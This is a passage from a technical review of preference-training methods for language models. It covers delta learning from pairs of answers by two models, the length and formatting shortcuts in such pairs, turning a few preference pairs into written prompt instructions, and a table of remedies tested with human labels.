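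The quality gap mattered here too. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale and then levelled off. Training a model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. Both answers in those pairs were better than the trained model's own, and training lowered the probability of both.

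Pairs from only two models have a weakness that more prompts don't remove. If the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a fraction p of its answers and the smaller one in a fraction q, a rule that looks only at that feature picks the preferred answer with accuracy

1/2 + |p − q| / 2

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for answers that the two models write independently. If p is 80% and q is 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time, whether there are 1,000 pairs or a million. A larger pool of models weakens the shortcut, provided the models that supply better answers don't share the habit.

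In one set of experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected ones. Three of the six models trained on these pairs got worse, and the other three stayed the same or improved less than they did when trained on answers from many models ranked by a judge. The preferred answer was the longer one in 82% of the Qwen3 pairs. In pairs from two OLMo 2 models, length didn't distinguish preferred from rejected answers, but on mathematics problems a classifier given only formatting scored 0.83 at separating them, where guessing scores 0.5. All the runs divided each log-ratio by the answer's length, which reduces length bias but leaves formatting as a shortcut.

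Curci and colleagues next drew answers from nine models without a judge. For three of the four models they trained, the average gain was larger than with a single pair of source models. For Gemma 2 2B, for example, it rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The gains were still well below those from judged data. They didn't retrain the models without the formatting differences, so the evidence that those differences caused the poor results is indirect.

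The two studies are hard to reconcile, perhaps partly because they used different tests. A chat test judged by a language model accounted for about 2.2 points of the 6.2-point gain that Geng and colleagues reported, and Curci and colleagues used no such test. But Geng and colleagues also reported gains in mathematics and instruction following, so the choice of tests can't fully explain the difference. The two groups also trained different models and used different source models.

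Both studies judged the trained models by test scores, so the effect on variety is uncertain, but there is reason to worry about it. In the news-summary experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, training on a larger model's preferred summaries cut variety sharply. Curci and colleagues note that the developers of Olmo 3 used pairs from two models, and Olmo 3 lost variety during DPO.

### Turning pairs into written instructions

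A developer with very few preference pairs can leave the model's weights unchanged and add instructions to the prompt instead. In *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs and proposes rules that explain the choices. Software groups similar rules and removes duplicates, then keeps the rules that predict the preferred answer in held-out pairs. Another language model turns these rules into 150 to 300 words of instructions, which go before every user's request.

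They compared these instructions with DPO on 1,000 pairs, using LoRA and the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Across seven datasets, another language model chose the answers written under the instructions over DPO's in 58–83% of comparisons, and in 75% on average.

That average probably overstates the advantage. The same judge preferred the instructed answers to the original model's 70% of the time, and DPO's answers to the original model's 71% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two methods with those win rates should be about equal when compared directly. The judge's three verdicts were also inconsistent for 13–25% of requests, forming a loop in which it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

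The effect of adding pairs is just as uncertain. The text of the paper gives average win rates over DPO of 0.664 with 10 pairs and 0.698 with 20, but these exclude two of the seven datasets. Across all seven, the averages are 0.639 with 10 pairs, 0.650 with 20 and 0.623 with 50. On one dataset, the win rate fell from 0.93 with 20 pairs to 0.27 with 30. Choosing pairs at random worked better than choosing those with the largest quality gaps, unlike in the DPO experiments.

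Instructions worked least well on the broadest human preferences. On the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, they beat the original model 55% of the time, while DPO beat it 70%. Compared directly with DPO, instructions from 20 pairs had a win rate of 58% with one judge and 29% with another. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that preferences covering every kind of request don't fit into a short list of rules.

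Instructions can't make the model memorise its training pairs in its weights, but they can still overfit to the choices of 20 people, or of one person. Developers can at least read the instructions and delete a rule that asks for longer answers only because the sample happened to favour them. Removing the instructions also restores the original model, including the variety of its answers, but Krishnan and colleagues didn't measure that variety while the model was following the instructions.

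### Which remedies people's labels have tested

| Remedy | Labels in the trials | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset for strong preferences | 5,000–10,000 classifier-labelled pairs; human ratings for 20,000 posts | Better with classifier labels, uncertain with human ratings | Unknown |
| Length correction | About 61,000 machine-rated pairs | Mixed | Unknown |
| Supervised training on close pairs | 7,000 and 61,000 machine-rated pairs | Better on most tests | Unknown |
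| Rare good answers over common poor ones | Reward-model scores | Falls as ρ rises | Rises with ρ |
| Variety rewards for text | Reward-model scores on 10,000 prompts | Often better, with some losses | Usually higher |
| Pairs from two weak models | Model size as the label, on large sets of prompts | Disputed | Unknown |
| Written instructions | 10–50 pairs, some with human labels | Close to DPO, except on broad preferences | Unknown |

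Most of the trials that relied on a few thousand human judgements or fewer were outside text. For movement, they tested LoRA, IPO and the removal of weak preferences; for speech, new pairs in each round; and for music, a reward for variety. Of these, only the movement study measured variety per prompt, which fell with every loss it tested.
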